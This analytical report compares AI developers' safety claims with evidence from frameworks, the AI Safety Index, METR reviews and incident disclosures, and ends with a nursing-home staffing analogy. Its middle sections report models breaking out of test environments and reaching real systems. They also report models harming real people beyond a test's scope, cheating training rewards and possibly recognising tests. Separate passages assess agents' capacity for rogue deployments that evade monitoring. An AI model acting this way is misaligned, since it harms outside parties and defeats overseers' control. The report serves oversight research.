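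| Analysis: setting thresholds and limits | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The difference is largest for governance, where companies can most easily borrow from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a bank's chief risk officer. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

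Anthropic's score of 34% is based on whether commitments were present in its documents, not on how good they were or whether the company kept them. Stelling and colleagues warned that the documents may not reflect actual practice. They also accepted that low scores may be natural for a young field judged by criteria from industries with decades of experience.

Weak promises limit what outsiders can learn from a developer's record. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. A developer with a vague framework may therefore have a clean compliance record only because it committed to very little.

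### What developers disclose

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on testing, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the four indicators for the commitment on researching risks to society are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

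A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers used only what companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest at 13% (four).

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. The three indicators here were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These figures imply that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged about 54%:

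17% × 16 / 5 ≈ 54%.

A company that scored zero here may still guard its weights and have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the signatories largely don't develop models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged all this, but thought it fair to judge companies by their disclosures because the commitments were so public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

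Weight security has to be maintained every day, so if developers fall short more often on continuous operations than on one-off published acts, the shortfall should appear there. The 17% figure measures how little companies have said about their security, so it can't be used as evidence of this. Their actual security could be far better or far worse than the figure suggests.

### The AI Safety Index

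The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines companies' promises, disclosure and conduct in one grade. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their letter grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

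| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 of a point, and one passage of the index gives it a C+ anyway.

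The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, partly because the index marks companies down for missing information. Its analysis of whistleblowing policies rates 29 features from 0 to 10 and gives 0 where there is no information. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and averaged 0.0. Mistral states that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but the institute found no public copy of the policy, and Mistral averaged 0.5. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't reply loses credit for that as well as for the missing answers.

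The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It gives companies a zero where they disclose nothing, which makes the lowest grades hard to interpret. An F for DeepSeek could reflect dangerous work, or ordinary work that the company doesn't describe. This scoring may still encourage companies to publish more. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

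Companies can also be criticised for what they disclose. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after staff were already using it widely. The index criticises this and wrongly adds that no other company disclosed the timing. Its own evidence sheet records Meta's answer that its external tests were complete before broad internal use.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Its models are "open weight", meaning anyone can download and modify them. Mistral told Axios that its business customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that independently scrutinised models are a check on a few companies privately deciding what is safe.

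The objection is reasonable for some indicators. A company that doesn't run the deployed model can't filter its traffic or quickly roll back every copy. But it can still have a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI told the institute that before releasing an open-weight model, it trained the model on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Mistral's last place therefore partly reflects its choice of product and partly its failure to do or publish things that it could have despite that choice.

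The index also reflects its makers' views. Axios says the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could disagree with that call and still run its safety tests well. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful than the grades for measuring the gap between self-assessment and practice, because readers can compare what a company told the institute with other information.

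### Survey answers compared with other evidence

The institute asked how far companies had put their safety frameworks into practice. Google gave the most confident answer, saying it had fully implemented every measure required by its framework and by the risks it had detected. Anthropic and Meta claimed to have implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The reviewers graded the frameworks, not their implementation, and put Anthropic first (B−), then OpenAI (C+), Google (C) and Meta (C−).

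Reviewers also noted that Google had "no formal audit" of its safety evaluations, so only Google's own statement supports its answer that its framework is "fully implemented". The lack of an audit doesn't contradict that answer, because a company can fully implement a framework that requires no audit. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

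Google also contradicted itself in another answer. The survey asked whether it had released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google chose the option that it had modified the model further but had described all the changes in the documentation. Its explanation, however, said that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card did not mention them. It referred instead to a fuller report on the previous model. The outside assessor's evidence sheet for reviewers includes the option Google chose but not the explanation, although the reviewers also received the full survey. Google's self-assessment therefore overstated its disclosure and the assessor repeated the overstatement, though this did little harm if the changes were as small as Google says.

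Z.ai reported that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models and monitors suspicious outputs live. The institute found no public plan for any of this. Z.ai could have these safeguards without publishing a plan, but nothing outside the survey supports its claim.

In its survey answer, OpenAI described a system that monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed a gap in its monitoring of training runs. Training runs are not standard deployments, so the answer may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have thought it covered more than it did.

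Anthropic gave a much less specific answer when asked which safeguards it required for internal use. It described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the kind of harm and the purpose. The institute sent out the survey in April 2026. Anthropic did not disclose the lapse in its biological weapons filter until August, so the reviewers did not know about it when they gave the company their highest overall grade.

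Outsiders can compare Meta's written whistleblowing policy with its behaviour. The institute gave the policy full marks for prohibiting retaliation but zero for making exceptions to non-disparagement agreements, under which former staff promise not to criticise the company. Meta has enforced such an agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The reviewers considered Meta's record inconsistent with its policy, but it is consistent with the policy's zero score on non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who had read only the part on retaliation would have expected staff to be freer to speak than they are. Wynn-Williams's case did not arise from an AI safety report, so it is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat one.

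### Releases that critics say broke the rules

None of these scores measures how well a developer's safeguards work. Independent tests in July 2026 found that some developers' safeguards were much stronger than others'. Outsiders can also compare a company's public actions with its written rules.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four such cases from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often developers keep them. The cases also differ in kind. In a breach, the company does something its current rule forbids. In a disputed reading, the company and its critics disagree about what the rule requires. A company may also change the rule, which isn't a breach.

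In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that classification requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The framework's examples include an AI monitor that watches what the model does, human approval of its actions, and logs that nobody can edit. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

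OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it did not believe this model could. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. The framework passage quoted in the index supports them, since it ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity classification and does not mention autonomy.

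A second weakness in OpenAI's reading is that, according to Gallagher, the company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI could not be confident that the model fell outside the requirement even under its own reading. In a later survey answer, OpenAI came closer to the critics' position in practice. It said that a High cybersecurity rating makes internal use a risk worth managing, gave long-range autonomy as an example of something that could increase that risk, and described monitoring its coding agents. The reading remains disputed because no independent body can rule on it, but the critics have the stronger argument.

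On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computation on a problem. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had also run further evaluations, which showed that the update was safe to release. The following week the company launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that people used an unannounced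 model for seven days while Google referred to tests of its predecessor.

That inference is plausible but unproven, since some of the higher score could come from the extra computation. But the rule applies to a large increase in performance whatever the cause, so Google's first answer would not excuse it from testing even if Deep Think did run on the old model. Its second answer, that it did evaluations, might satisfy the rule, since evaluations are what the rule requires as Gallagher quotes it. The public can't check this because Google did not publish those evaluations at the time.

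Google's survey answers add to the confusion about what counts as a new model. In one, it said that it counted 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship model under its framework, but in another it linked to the 3.1 Pro model card to describe the tests on "our last release of a new model". The tests on 3.1 Pro eventually found better cyber skills than in 3.0 Pro, enough to reach Google's early-warning level but not its critical one. So there is no sign that the release was dangerous, and not enough public evidence to call it a breach.

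In the clearest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of an AI system is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do.

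This was a breach of the rule as Gallagher reports it. The model exceeded the limit by almost 22 points, and Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models. If the framework did contain one, the dispute would be over whether xAI had drawn the rule too narrowly. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, one point below the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it fits the rule only as a rate of lying.) A slightly different set of questions could have put the model over the limit, so the result offers little reassurance.

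The disputes in the OpenAI and Google cases were about phrases that the developer had written and then interpreted for itself. This fits the prediction that gaps are larger where developers write their own criteria. xAI had the same problem despite using a precise number, because it also decided which models the number covered. Reviewers for the index similarly criticized xAI's framework for lacking a procedure that connects a crossed threshold to the release decision.

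### Rules that changed

Anthropic's case involves no breach. The company published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that this split the company's commitments into a detailed policy that isn't legally binding and a binding one that defines levels of risk but doesn't require particular safeguards at each level. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to meet.

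However, according to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework shares many risk categories and thresholds with the other document and adds harmful manipulation and cyberattacks. Anthropic evidently regards the framework as more than a legal formality. When the institute asked whether the company had a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, safe and beneficial, Anthropic replied with a link to the framework. The institute found no explicit strategy there or elsewhere. The law allows a developer to write a modest framework, so the disagreement is about whether the standard is strong enough.

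In February 2026 Anthropic also replaced its pledge to pause with a narrower commitment to delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his is an insider's account of how a strict rule can bias a company's assessment of itself. By that reasoning, a weaker rule could make Anthropic's assessments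 more honest, while committing the company to do less in response to the results.

Other leading developers have loosened their rules too. The Future of Life Institute traces the changes through successive versions of their frameworks:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It "would put on hold" deployment or development | Its response "may involve" a hold; since version 3.0, no commitment |
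| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level; "Do not release" at the high level | "Develop with Mitigations"; "Deploy with mitigations" |
| OpenAI | It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

The reviewers described this as moving the goalposts. Some of the changes may be sensible, since the first frameworks dealt with systems that didn't exist yet. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons. A compliance check doesn't show the difference either. If Google now continued work that version 1.0 of its framework would have put on hold, an auditor using version 3.1 would find no breach of a commitment to pause.

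## What inside access and incidents have shown

Reviewers who see confidential material can check the reasoning behind a developer's verdict, while people working from public documents often have to trust that reasoning. METR has done this most often for Anthropic. Its publications list, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews, but each time it also found fault with some of the reasoning or with a narrower finding.

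| Review | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | A model might act on bad aims without visibly reasoning about them |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Tests might miss misbehaviour if the model recognises them as tests |
| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | The evidence did not establish the conclusion |
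| October 2026: misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Low | Weaknesses in the method |
| November 2026: automated research by the same models | Low | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic wrote the first of these assessments as practice for obligations it might take on later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own, against people's intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They argued that Claude Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

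For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR interviewed key employees and gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so the public can't judge them. METR also compared the public report with the full one and found the redactions small and reasonable.

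METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic had evidence that Opus 4 struggled to conceal a complicated plan. METR pointed out that "instinctual" misbehaviour might not need a plan, though it thought such misbehaviour unlikely in Opus 4. Anthropic also cited how easily hostile prompts could manipulate the model as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex tasks. METR gave this evidence almost no weight because it saw little connection between the two.

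An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then corrected much of its report, which reduced the count in the final review to three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The corrections improved the report, but readers can't see how far Anthropic's first draft overstated its case. In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised texts, and advised readers to use the review of the original.

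METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report and other internal material. It worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better during them. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that they could have missed more. METR thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

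METR still agreed with the rating, partly because the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident. But in January 2026, an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

METR's statement was accurate, since the January incident happened in a test and not in public use. One break-in also does not make a catastrophe likely. But the company and its reviewer both relied on a record that omitted the incident, and an outsider who depends on a developer's records will miss what they leave out. The 2014 audit of 25 US nursing homes had a similar weakness. Unlike the studies that started from hospital claims, it drew its cases from the homes' own assessments, so it could miss a fall that a home had not recorded.

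### A conclusion without enough evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

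An invented example illustrates the problem with a small sample. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do their job, and all ten say no. If 26% of the whole staff would have said yes, ten randomly chosen people would still all say no about 5% of the time:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

By the usual statistical standard, the survey therefore can't rule out that a quarter of the staff would disagree. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. In the invented survey, losing one of the ten answers would raise the 26% to about 28%, so such a miscount matters much less than the sample size.

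METR's broader objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility of models greatly speeding up AI research before they could automate all of it, which could also be dangerous.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions to the report, and its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

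Anthropic had therefore overstated the strength of its case, but METR did not find that the company had understated the risk. Anthropic's staff may have had good unwritten reasons for their conclusion. Even so, if a conclusion is correct but poorly supported, outsiders have little reason to trust the next one, which will concern a more capable model.

### The autumn reviews

By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that assessment in October using only the company's internal report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. After feedback from Anthropic, the reviewers made minor changes to their wording and methodology but not to their conclusions. Their agreement is weaker support for the rating than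 METR's agreement in May, which drew on tests METR had run itself. Anthropic has since started to give a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

For the November review of automated research, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. It rated the risk as low but suspected that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic assessed the risk correctly but was too favourable about the threshold.

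Anthropic's own results make the suspicion reasonable. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The company's best task-based tests had also become too easy to measure further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in its rating of this risk than before.

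### METR's assessment of four companies

The reviews of Anthropic's reports started from the company's own argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead made its own assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers. Each also provided confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

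METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that between mid-February and mid-March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

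This finding is consistent with Anthropic's statement from the same period that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, because staff could probably shut down a small rogue deployment before it did great harm. But the rating doesn't show how many of the safeguards against a catastrophe still work. Someone who had read only "very low" might not have guessed that agents could start a rogue deployment at all.

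The companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, until they approved the use of their confidential information, they could leave the exercise without any public notice. Readers therefore could not tell from the report whether any companies besides the four named had begun the exercise and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

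METR says that it depends on good relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices would tend to make the published account more favorable to developers. They also prevent readers from using it to tell which company's self-assessments are least accurate.

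OpenAI said in its survey answer that it monitored all standard internal coding agent deployments. In a later exercise at the company, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined a wider range of activity and estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, as reported by Constantin, 2026, in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

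### A filter that never covered the feedback platforms

None of METR's five reviews dealt with biological weapons, the subject of Anthropic's most serious disclosure in August 2026. The company's blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. The Next Web dates the start of this gap to May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. The platforms had therefore lacked the classifiers from the start, rather than losing them through a later malfunction.

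To find the problem, someone had to list every way people could reach the models and confirm that the filter was running on each. An alarm that goes off when a safeguard stops working would not have caught it, because this filter had never started.

The lapse led Anthropic to correct its February rating for chemical and biological weapons. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because it had become less certain, even though its detailed argument pointed to a very low risk. The new misalignment rating also covers newer models, so the February one may have been right at the time.

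Whether the rating for automated research changed is less clear. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes it as staying at low, but METR's review gives the February conclusion as very low. Reviewers don't always treat these words as exact points on a scale either. METR's 2025 review called the risk of sabotage low in the summary and very low in the detailed findings.

The August document contained other unflattering disclosures. Mowshowitz's list includes a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an external review of the report, and Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time.

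### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' systems. Developers often run cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real targets.

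OpenAI was the first to disclose that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form their own view of what the models had done. OpenAI could redact their account, but METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted.

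OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment it had sealed off. Anthropic then searched its own records in July and, on the 30th, reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

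Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This first search missed a further set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. The set included the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic might never have found that incident if it had not been preparing to show the records to an outsider.

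Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents again, but no others that were as serious. Since the search detected all four known cases, it would probably have detected other obvious ones. But it could cover only what Anthropic had logged, and it relied on one of the company's models to judge the behaviour of others.

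AISI noticed a separate incident in its own testing and reported it on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%). AISI usually allowed internet access in such tests and had done so deliberately here, not through misconfiguration, so it was relying on the model to stay within the exercise. Outside testers can evidently misjudge their own precautions too, and AISI has since stopped allowing access as standard.

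### Why Anthropic did not notice earlier

Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but Anthropic says that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find rare events. If three incidents each took up one of 141,000 transcripts, a random check of 1% of them would have had only about a 3% chance of including even one:

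1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03.

Mowshowitz uses the late discovery to question the August risk report, which relies partly on Anthropic's ability to notice serious misbehaviour in its logs. Anthropic had not noticed three break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

Staff also sometimes ignored warnings they did receive. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments, and over the next month it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer.

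After the summer incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It now asks testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed, and its own tests now include a monitor that can block an escape attempt as it happens. It also checked recent internal tests run inside its own containment tools. No model had broken out, but models had exploited various configuration errors, none of which led to harm outside.

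Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. Mowshowitz, recounting a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. In its August account, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models. It said the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The test's false statement that there was no internet access may have contributed to their confusion.

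### How the predictions hold up

The clear mistakes in these cases all made developers look safer than they were, which fits the prediction that most errors overstate safety. Anthropic's rating for biological weapons was too low, its test environments were open when it thought they were closed, and its first count of incidents missed one. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold also suggest an error in this direction, and none of these outside reviewers found a developer too cautious.

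The evidence that developers overstate their safety is weaker than it looks. When a company rates a risk as very low, a reviewer has almost no room to call the rating too pessimistic. Incidents are also failures by definition, and nobody publishes a report when a test environment turns out to be more secure than expected. Most of the errors come from one company, and four of the incidents involved the same evaluation partner, so they can't be counted as independent.

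The evidence also fits the prediction that gaps would be larger in continuous operations than in published acts. Anthropic produced its February and August risk reports about six months apart, as it had promised, while its filter and its monitoring both had gaps. However, the prediction was that a safeguard would work until something disabled it, and the filter had missed the feedback platforms from the start. People may not think of the overlooked activities as using a model. They included contractors rating a model's answers, partners testing it, and, at OpenAI, some training runs that went unmonitored. A developer that thinks mainly about customers when it lists its risks could easily leave these out.

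These cases give little support to the prediction that gaps are larger where the developer wrote the criterion. METR questioned how Anthropic had applied its own early-warning threshold but accepted all five overall ratings. The company chose the terms "low" and "very low", and METR may have accepted the ratings partly because such vague terms are easy to agree with. The most definite errors concerned plain facts, such as whether a filter was running or a test was connected to the internet. None of these cases allows a comparison with a criterion that someone else had fixed in advance.

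They also do not show whether gaps are smaller where staff can speak safely. METR did ask about whistleblowing in 2025, but testing that prediction would require comparing companies.

Developers that let reviewers in may not be typical. They may be more careful than their competitors, or more confident about what a reviewer will find, and in either case the gaps at other companies could well be larger. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index, and none is among the four companies METR assessed.

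## Designs that replace the self-report with independent measurement

METR's review of Anthropic in March 2026 relied on company records that omitted a break-in by a Claude model. An assessor can avoid this problem by measuring conduct independently of the organisation's account. Regulators and researchers in other fields have tried this with automatic records, surprise and random inspections, and observation of ordinary work.

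### Payroll records in nursing homes

Until April 2018, the staffing ratings of US nursing homes relied on the homes' own reports of how many nurses and aides they had in the two weeks before an inspection. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the ratings, did not verify them. Homes could sometimes guess when inspectors would come and bring in extra staff, according to KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’*. CMS then switched to payroll records, which it had been collecting since 2016. Homes submit the hours they paid each member of their care staff for every day of the year, so they can't present their best two weeks as typical.

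Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski compared nursing homes' self-reported staffing with payroll records in a study of 15,399 homes that covered the year to March 2018. Self-reported staffing was higher than the payroll records showed in 70% of homes, and the discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes, according to McKnight's in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. HealthDay (2019) reports that average hours were lower in the payroll data for every type of nursing staff and every kind of owner. KFF Health News had earlier analysed more than 14,000 homes and also found lower staffing in the payroll data for seven out of ten, with an average decrease of 12%.

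In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski said the difference was likely because the old figures were self-reported and covered an unusual period. Staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during it and then fell, so a home that truthfully reported two weeks of staffing could still overstate its usual level.

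Suppose a care home provides 3.5 hours of care per resident per day for 50 weeks of the year and 4.0 hours in the two weeks before its inspection, but reports 4.2. Its average for the year is about 3.5, so its report is about 0.7 hours too high. The home overstated its care in those two weeks by 0.2 hours. The other 0.5 comes from reporting on those two weeks instead of the whole year, and an auditor who checked the home's records for those weeks would not detect it.

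CMS discouraged comparisons between the two sets of figures because they covered different periods and counted hours differently. A nursing home trade group likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Critics also argued that payroll data can understate staffing, because homes must deduct half-hour meal breaks and may omit salaried staff's hours beyond 40 a week. Geng and colleagues replied that four out of five nursing home employees are paid hourly. Some of the 12% decrease may still come from the change in definitions, but that change can't explain the rise in staffing around inspections, which appears within the payroll data itself.

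The daily records also showed understaffed days that an average hides. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work, although the rules require one for eight hours a day. Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, had previously reported staffing levels similar to those in its payroll records, but each aide there looked after eight residents on the best-staffed days and 18 on the worst.

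After CMS switched to payroll records, many homes kept their star rating even though the records showed fewer staff than they had reported, because CMS awards stars by comparing homes with one another. Grabowski told McKnight's that most of the other published quality measures still came from the homes themselves and that CMS rarely audited them.

### Whether homes still game the staffing figures

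Nursing homes have adapted to the way CMS uses the payroll data. In 2018 CMS announced that it would give its lowest staffing rating to any home with at least seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse. *Some Nursing Homes’ Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the number of homes reporting such days then fell by 27%, while the number reporting days with some nurse hours, but fewer than the required eight, rose by 7%. HHS OIG thought this suggested an overall improvement, and it probably was one, since a nurse for four hours is better than none. But the figures would look much the same if some homes had done only enough to avoid the penalty.

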